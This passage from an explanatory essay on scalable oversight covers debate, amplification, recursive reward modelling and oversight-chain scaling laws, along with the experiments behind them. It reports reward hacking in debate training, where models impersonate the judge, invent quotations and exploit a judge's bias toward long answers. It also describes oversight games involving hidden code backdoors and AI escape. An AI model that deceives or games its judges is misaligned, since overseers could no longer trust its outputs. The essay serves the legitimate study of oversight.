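5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both towards winning.

After training, a company can use the model's answers without holding a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate either, because a reward model can judge most of them.

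Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Either debater would lose the debate if they switched to another destination, such as Hawaii, partway through.

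Debate helps a weaker judge only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep inventing claims that fit everything already said, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit. Suppose the debaters can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't. Alice points out the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed the animal is a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the spot. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games of this kind, but they treat the general claim as a hypothesis to test.

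### How the judge can check a single step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about computer code. For the agent that replaces a payment library, it might go like this:

1. Bob claims that the new refund function returns the wrong amount for a particular order.
2. Alice traces the function step by step and defends the amount.
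3. Bob accepts every step except one, a call to the library's rounding function.
4. Alice quotes the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the company's servers run an older version, which rounds differently.

The judge only has to look up which version the servers run. If the change has 3,000 lines and careful reading takes ten seconds a line, reading all of it would take more than eight hours, while the lookup might take a minute.

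The judge never reads the rest of the code. If Bob turns out to be wrong about the version, the judge has some reason to trust the other 3,000 lines, but only because training pushed Bob to attack the worst fault it could find. Saving the judge's attention this way therefore depends on a capable critic.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how much debate could help a weaker judge. They assumed a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. If a single AI system shows this judge an answer, the judge can settle only questions whose answers are quick to check. If two systems debate with perfect play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited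 in the same way, however long it takes.

If both debaters play perfectly, a single debate can represent all the other debates they could have had. Alice can then win only if she has an opening statement she can defend against any reply Bob makes, at every step, until the judge agrees with her.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has done ten additions and one test for primality. Counting the primes without the debaters would have taken 1,024 tests. For numbers up to about a billion, the debate would need only 30 rounds.

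Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. The number of bits (yes-or-no pieces of information) the judge reads is at most:

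log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits, and doubling the length adds only one more. But the debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, and every step follows an exact rule. Questions such as whether code will be easy to maintain don't break down into steps like these.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to show where. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

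Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when in fact it is the product of two large primes. With a quick test, both she and her opponent, Bob, can learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that encryption relies on it. Without knowing the factors herself, Alice divides the possible values of the smaller one into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. If Bob guesses which one, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and after three rounds of splitting his chance is 1 in 1,000. He usually ends up challenging a true claim and loses.

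According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments. One solution is to have Alice write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. For the payment library, she would have to document how and why every part of the code works, which would lose much of the advantage of focusing on one dispute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposed solution is prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until a part is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she didn't.

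In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can always win, and that Bob can hold a dishonest one in check without much more computing power than the prover uses. For the honest prover to win, two conditions have to hold. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole:

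chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one part is wrong

An argument with a small ρ is stable. For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so the conclusion can fail only if each of the 40 has about a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. In a proof of 20 steps that must all be correct, ρ can be as high as 20, and a 5% doubt about each step could undermine the whole proof. Bob could therefore defeat a valid proof by expressing a little doubt about every step.

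If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the procedure rejects the claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The more serious practical difficulty may be that the guaranteed reward is small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/256, while the last round alone can bring a gain or loss of up to 1. Training would have to detect this small advantage among much larger random swings. The limit on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

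The current version of the proof dates from July 2026. An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The theorem describes the best strategies for both sides but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them. It also assumes that the person's final judgement is right.

### What early experiments found

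In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a small image-recognition program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters argued for different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, with the lying debater required to name a false digit at the start. When the lying debater could change its claim during the game, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

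Experiments with people and written stories gave mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which debate didn't help judges who had a short time to read the story. A 2023 experiment found that debate helped, but under different conditions. Its judges couldn't read the story at all, but they could question the debaters and let the debate run as long as they liked.

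Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. If the researchers assign the answer, the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores about 50%. If the consultant chooses the answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80%. Debate can therefore look better or worse depending on which version of consultancy researchers compare it with.

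In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate between strong language models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and programming. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting evidence the judge hadn't seen, not from better checking.

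### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate gives better labels for training when the judge can see the whole problem. One AI model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the judge saw the solution and its author's defence but no critic's response. This kind of consultancy is harder for debate to beat because the author chose the solution it defended.

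The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The judge's score averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved all of them would be right 70% of the time but score only about 41%.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
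| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen models shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the exact figures depend partly on their wording. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gains, since adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer didn't close the gap to debate in the two programming pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it.

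Where debate helped, the judge approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. Approving an incorrect solution does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards flawed work.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct from incorrect solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good at this as the judge alone, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so these five pairings can't show which matters more.

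Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before using debate. A developer can easily do this with programming problems that have known answers. Testing is much harder for research plans or economic policy, where the developer most needs help but has no reliable answers to test against.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique uses fewer resources than a full debate, but this result provides little support for the theory, which relies on long exchanges to let a weak judge settle very hard questions.

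### What debaters learn when training rewards winning

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate in training, whereas Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on their labels. The DeepMind model learned to solve mathematics problems, with its reward coming from a weaker AI judge that stayed the same throughout. In one version, the judge saw only the solution the model wrote as "Alice". In the other, the same model also played "Bob", who earned more when the judge rejected Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

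Without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

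Some of the stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only half of each batch of examples trained Alice to solve problems. But the models also learned different behaviors. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its answers included them by 30% of the way through training. With Bob, Alice didn't do this late in training, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

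Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a word limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake.

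Telling Bob to be honest made no difference. One set of instructions described Bob as an "honest broker" who should confirm correct solutions, but by late in training Bob rarely confirmed them and instead picked at details such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Training also taught Alice to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, because correct solutions won more often.

A weaker judge was easier to fool. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal helped the judge refocus on the mathematics and restored accuracy to nearly the level seen in debates with the normal judge. The rebuttal improved the judge's accuracy more than the quality of the debate, because Alice also used capital letters and made accusations.

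In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions by itself. The difficulty was convincing the judge, perhaps because its verdicts were too erratic or because it rarely revised them. This is a problem for debate, which requires that an honest debater who knows the truth can persuade the judge of it.

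A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable result. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the researchers had to limit the model's reasoning to leave it something to learn, because it could already solve most of the problems.

### Should the two sides cooperate instead?

If competition teaches models to exploit the judge, it might be better to have them work together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right.

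In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and could change their answers. A much weaker model then read the discussion and chose an answer.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
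| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. But one of the two answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50%, and the debates gave these judges almost no help in deciding which side to believe.

Collaboration also did slightly worse than always taking the answer of the better model in each pair, which was right on 64.6% of the questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. When the two models agreed, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. On the hardest questions, discussion often led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on the wrong answer, and the same judge scored 38.6%, compared with 58.0% when the models advised it separately.

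Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that a dishonest model would undermine both methods. Collaboration seems riskier in that case, because a judge who accepts nearly every answer the models agree on offers no protection if they share an error or work together to deceive. Debate at least gives one side a reason to expose the other. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debate than with collaboration, probably because they could follow the arguments.

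### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Each person chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy argued for its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

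About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. In a separate group that used consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but this change was not statistically significant.

These percentages mean that 38 of the 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. If they had all tossed coins, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time, so the final score alone is weak evidence that debate led people to the truth. The debate group also started below 50%, and some of the rise may come from people who guessed wrong the first time and guessed again. Chance could also explain the difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy. The stronger evidence that debate helped is that many more people switched from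 wrong to right than from right to wrong.

People who were more confident after a debate were also right more often. Of everyone who had read a debate on their question, including groups who went on to discuss it, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several people's verdicts by vote, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

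AI judges responded very differently to debate. With no beliefs assigned to them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate did help some models, so the "do not" in the paper's title is too strong.

The table compares the 2026 experiments. The mathematics row shows the accuracy of the model being trained, while the other rows show how well the judge did.

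| Task | Judge | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and grid puzzles | Weaker AI models | Skill | One model defending its own solution | 7 to 16 points better in three pairings, no clear effect in two |
| Training on mathematics | A weaker AI model | Skill | The same judge without a critic | 2 points better at the peak, and more stable |
| Difficult exam questions | Much weaker AI models | Knowledge and skill | Separate advice from two models | 8 points worse |
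| Science and technology | People | Knowledge | Their own earlier answers | 16 points better |
| Science and technology | AI models with no assigned beliefs | Often little | Their own earlier answers | 6 points better for GPT-5.2, 25 points worse for Gemma-3-4B |

The comparisons differ too much to rank the gains by size. But debate seems to help most when it gives the judge something new that the judge can assess, such as an unfamiliar fact or a mistake the judge had missed. The judges of the exam questions heard plenty of new information but couldn't tell which side was right.

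### Why AI judges are a poor guide to people

Carro and colleagues suggest that AI judges had less to gain because many of the facts were probably in their training data. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has much more room to get worse if it is misled than to improve, whereas the human participants started near chance.

Carro and colleagues also tried to make the AI judges more like people by giving them general beliefs about each topic. When told to hold correct beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time before the debates and 93.4% after them. When told to hold false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so in both cases it moved further towards the beliefs it was assigned. However, the model was partly following an instruction to play a role, and a person with false beliefs has no such instruction to keep them from changing their mind.

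Judging a debate may also be unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions directly. A debater that trains against an AI judge also learns that judge's weaknesses. A person would be unlikely to approve a solution because it contained the words "The judge is convinced". Results with AI judges could therefore make debate look worse than it would be with people.

They could also make it look better, because people have weaknesses of their own. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. If Alice starts with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have to rely on facts the judge rejects. They suggested training judges, choosing people who show less of this bias, or taking a majority vote, though a vote doesn't help against a bias most judges share. People may also catch less as a session goes on, as in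 Anthropic's approval trial.

Neither kind of experiment has tested human judges against debaters that have learned to exploit them. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters to persuade an AI judge. Carro and colleagues used human judges, but told their model what to argue without training it to persuade people.

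## Does splitting a task into parts let people oversee it?

A debate about the new payment code can lead the judge to a single disputed line. Amplification instead divides the whole job into pieces that people can check with AI help. If the change consists of 50 functions, 50 reviewers could each check one, and nobody would have to understand all 3,000 lines. But the functions might each look right and still fail to work together.

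### How iterated amplification works

Christiano and colleagues start with a person and an untrained model, and repeat five steps:

1. The person takes a question and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines the answers.
4. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The person moves on to harder questions, with copies of the improved model.

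One of their test tasks is like following a card through repeated, identical shuffles of a 64-card deck. Suppose the question is where the card ends up after 32 shuffles. The person can look up where a single shuffle moves any card. Two lookups give the card's position after two shuffles, and the model soon learns to answer such two-shuffle questions alone. The person can then find the position after four shuffles by asking the model where two shuffles move the card and asking again from the new position. Three more rounds extend this to 8, 16 and 32 shuffles, and no round requires the person to do anything harder than ask two questions in a row.

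The trained model no longer splits the question, and it may reach the answer by a completely different method. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient. But it is a drawback for oversight, because people have checked the pieces and not the method the final model uses. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also periodically inspect the model itself during training.

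For many questions, the person's values matter most when combining the answers. For example, to compare two designs for a city's transit system, copies of the model could estimate the costs, passenger numbers and risks, but somebody then has to decide how much extra cost a safer design is worth. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such judgements along with the skills.

The method doesn't need the team to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the competing interests that slow down human organisations.

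In the first experiments, a hand-written program rather than a person split the questions. On five algorithmic tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the loop can work when the right way to split a question is known, but the experiments could not test whether people can split real questions.

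The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues tested whether people working with a model do better than either would alone, as amplification requires, and they did. But the participants didn't have to split the questions into parts, and nobody trained the model on their answers, so the experiment covered only half of one round of amplification and training.

### Helpers that assist with judging

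Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the helpers for evaluation. People first train a model on tasks they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge the work of a more capable model, which helps them judge the next one, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. The person uses their output to score the novel, and a reward model learns to predict the scores. Each helper's task is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could check the helper's work.

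In the original version of amplification, the model learns to imitate the team's answer. In recursive reward modelling, it can try anything that might score well, so it may find solutions the team wouldn't have thought of, but it also has more room for reward hacking. For instance, if no helper checks whether the ending follows from the plot, the model isn't rewarded for writing one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list what to check and another look for anything the list leaves out.

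A helper can also write a critique. Bowman and colleagues describe an approach where people use a critic to supervise a model, and supervise the critic in the same way. In the debate experiments, good critics helped weaker judges, but critics trained to win also learned to exploit those judges, so the critic needs supervision.

### How errors add up

Both methods assume that somebody can split the task, that people can judge a part without seeing the rest, and that small errors don't accumulate.

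Suppose a task has 50 parts and each has a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A check that catches and corrects 80% of the errors reduces the error rate per part from 2% to 0.4%, which raises the chance that all 50 are right to 0.996^50, or about 82%.

The quality of the check therefore matters a lot. If the checker is a copy of the model that did the work, it may overlook the same mistakes. If the checker catches only 30% of mistakes, the chance that all 50 parts are right is about 49%.

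EleutherAI, a research group, measured how errors add up by giving GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions to evaluate. The model either answered directly or worked through each expression step by step.

| Levels of nesting | Direct answer correct | Step by step correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Splitting the problem helped at every level, and at three levels it made the model about eleven times as likely to be right. But the model still got most of those problems wrong, because one bad step was enough to make the answer wrong. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a better model could take many more steps before its errors mattered as much.

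Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would grow from one round of training to the next. They suggested using several helpers at once, or training helpers to look for and correct mistakes, so that small errors shrink instead of spreading.

### Can people judge a part without seeing the whole?

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can solve a hard problem even if each member sees only a small piece of it. In an experiment in late 2018, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. In the longest chain, of 41 people, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.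 The low success rate is only weak evidence against the idea, because the programmers had little practice at working this way and many problems got very little time.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the full review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

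The experiment used 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. At the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of about 69%. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. People who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance.

That is some evidence that people can catch a false claim without seeing the whole text. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. In the best version, a step passed only if almost all the judges' estimates were above 23%, so the result depended heavily on the most sceptical judges.

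Some errors occurred because no short quotation was enough to refute a false claim. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Anyone who had read the whole review would have known they were adults, because it mentioned, for example, that one had graduated from college, but these clues were spread throughout the text.

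Missing evidence also caused problems, because the second expert could reply only with quotations and couldn't quote what a review didn't contain. Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections, making each step simpler and using larger trees of claims, but had not yet tested these changes. If each step is simpler, an argument needs more steps, and each one is another chance for an error.

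### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI tried splitting on a much larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text it summarized, either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so they could judge the summary of a whole novel without reading the novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that having someone read the whole book for each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much.

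The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average.

Summaries of whole books scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up from one level to the next. Their supervision method makes these errors hard to notice. If a character faints in a passage and the model writes in its summary that the character dies, the person judging the next level sees the death in the text being summarized and marks a summary that repeats it as accurate. Splitting the task does let someone who doubts the death trace it back through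 the summaries to the original passage, but they first need a reason to doubt it.

Some errors began in the lowest-level summaries because a passage couldn't be understood correctly without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage. The model received earlier summaries along with each passage, but these didn't always contain the necessary context. Other information was lost when the model summarised its own summaries. If a romance develops through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they are the main story.

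More encouragingly, a model trained only on the first section of each book (about a dozen passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well on whole books as a model trained at every level. Feedback on a small part of the work was enough to teach the model to do the rest. But Wu and colleagues found further training at the higher levels difficult, and the last model they trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it.

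They also left out a step of amplification, which is training a model to summarise a whole book at once. Their result therefore supports splitting as a way to collect feedback but doesn't test the full amplification loop.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

A fixed program can split a book into parts, but harder tasks require judgment about where to divide them. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes using a powerful planner model to divide these tasks. A second model, about as capable as a person, solves each part and judges whether the solution fits human values. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct.

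People can't judge the complete solution, so the proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation. This is the hypothesis that a planner trained with feedback only on the parts will also combine them in ways people would approve of.

They show how this could fail with an agent that books a restaurant for a group. Its three parts ask each person for their preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. If the agent uses them in that order, it makes one booking. But suppose it books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits everyone. If five people each name four restaurants and no two name the same one, it would make 20 bookings. Every part works as intended, and the group still gets a table, but the other 19 restaurants may hold tables that the group won't use.

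Mai and colleagues suggest measuring how often this happens with a sandwiching experiment on risky tasks that require expertise. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts, and the evaluation would test the complete solution. If the experts approved of the parts but objected to the whole, the hypothesis would have failed for that type of task. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the hypothesis holds.

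They also suggest three ways to make failure less likely. Developers could limit how the planner combines parts, for example by banning loops inside loops, which would have prevented the 20 bookings. Developers could also keep the parts about as hard as a person can handle, because very simple parts leave more of the difficult reasoning to the step that nobody checks. Or the planner could summarise its complete solution for the human-level model to judge, although that model might not detect omissions in the summary.

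The proposed reward could work against the second of these suggestions. It adds up the scores of all the parts, so if every good part scores 1, a plan with 20 easy parts gets four times as much reward from its parts as a plan with five harder ones. Training might then favour cutting tasks into trivial pieces. Using the average score instead would remove this incentive.

The proposal is attractive because people could change their guidance later. Suppose they decide that a booking agent should no longer tell restaurants about a guest's medical conditions. They would retrain the human-level model on simple examples they can judge. That model would then score the parts of a plan differently, and further training would adjust the planner. Nobody would have to evaluate the planner's most complicated plans. This should work for rules about individual parts. But a rule against holding several tables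 at once concerns the whole plan, so feedback on separate parts might not teach it.

Mai and colleagues contrast this with recursive reward modelling, which they describe as removing people after the first round. But in the original proposal, by Leike and colleagues, people give feedback in every round, although they do a smaller share of the work as they rely more on the helpers. The difference may be small in practice, since a person who depends on many layers of helpers may have little idea what they are approving.

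### Chains in which each system oversees a stronger one

If a model can help people oversee a slightly stronger one, they could repeat the process until they are overseeing a system far beyond their own abilities. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often oversight would succeed at every step.

They used Elo scores, a rating system from chess. A player's chance of winning is:

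1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's score − player's score) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They then had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and worked out how skill in each role increased with general ability.

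| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and the estimates already assume the best number of links in the chain. Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. As the gap grows, the estimated success rate generally falls further, and in debate it levels off at about 50%.

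A chain succeeds only if every link does, so adding links does not always help. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 100 points of skill in either role. In a game that favours neither side, an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two links of 200 points, each link succeeds 24% of the time and the chain succeeds only 6% of the time. If the rules instead give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points in every link, a single link succeeds 50% of the time. Two links each succeed 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four links, the chain's success rate falls to 52%.

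Choosing tasks that favour the overseer may therefore matter more than building longer chains. Engels and colleagues also recommend tasks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. Their fitted lines showed this advantage in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but not in Backdoor Code. Stronger models won more often there because more of the faults they wrote worked, not because they hid them better.

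These percentages are rough estimates for simple games. The researchers told the models to deceive the overseer, and the models might have behaved differently if they had learned to deceive in training. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing a clever escape is easier than carrying one out. The researchers also tested the links separately and assumed that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The models, including GPT-4o, are well behind today's best. The results are more useful for comparing types of oversight than for predicting whether a given company would lose control of its AI.

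A company that keeps building stronger systems would also have to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues calculate a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to half. If each round had a 10% chance of a permanent failure, the half-life would be about seven rounds.

### Errors that all the reviewers share

Some AI companies hope to use this kind of chain for safety research itself, with each generation of AI agents helping to show that the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead researchers to trust a dangerous system even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate.

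Some tasks, called "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is wrong in systematic ways. One example is deciding how far a test result from a small model applies to a much larger one. If a safety assessment is split into smaller questions, this judgement becomes one of them and still has to be made. Most proposals for splitting tasks assume that a person can judge each part correctly, but even experts may disagree about this one.

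Combining the answers causes another problem. Suppose ten studies test a new system for signs of danger, and each has a 20% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss a dangerous system is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss the danger. The chance of missing it is then at least 1 in 20. Each study might be good by itself, and someone who checked them one at a time could overlook the shared assumption.

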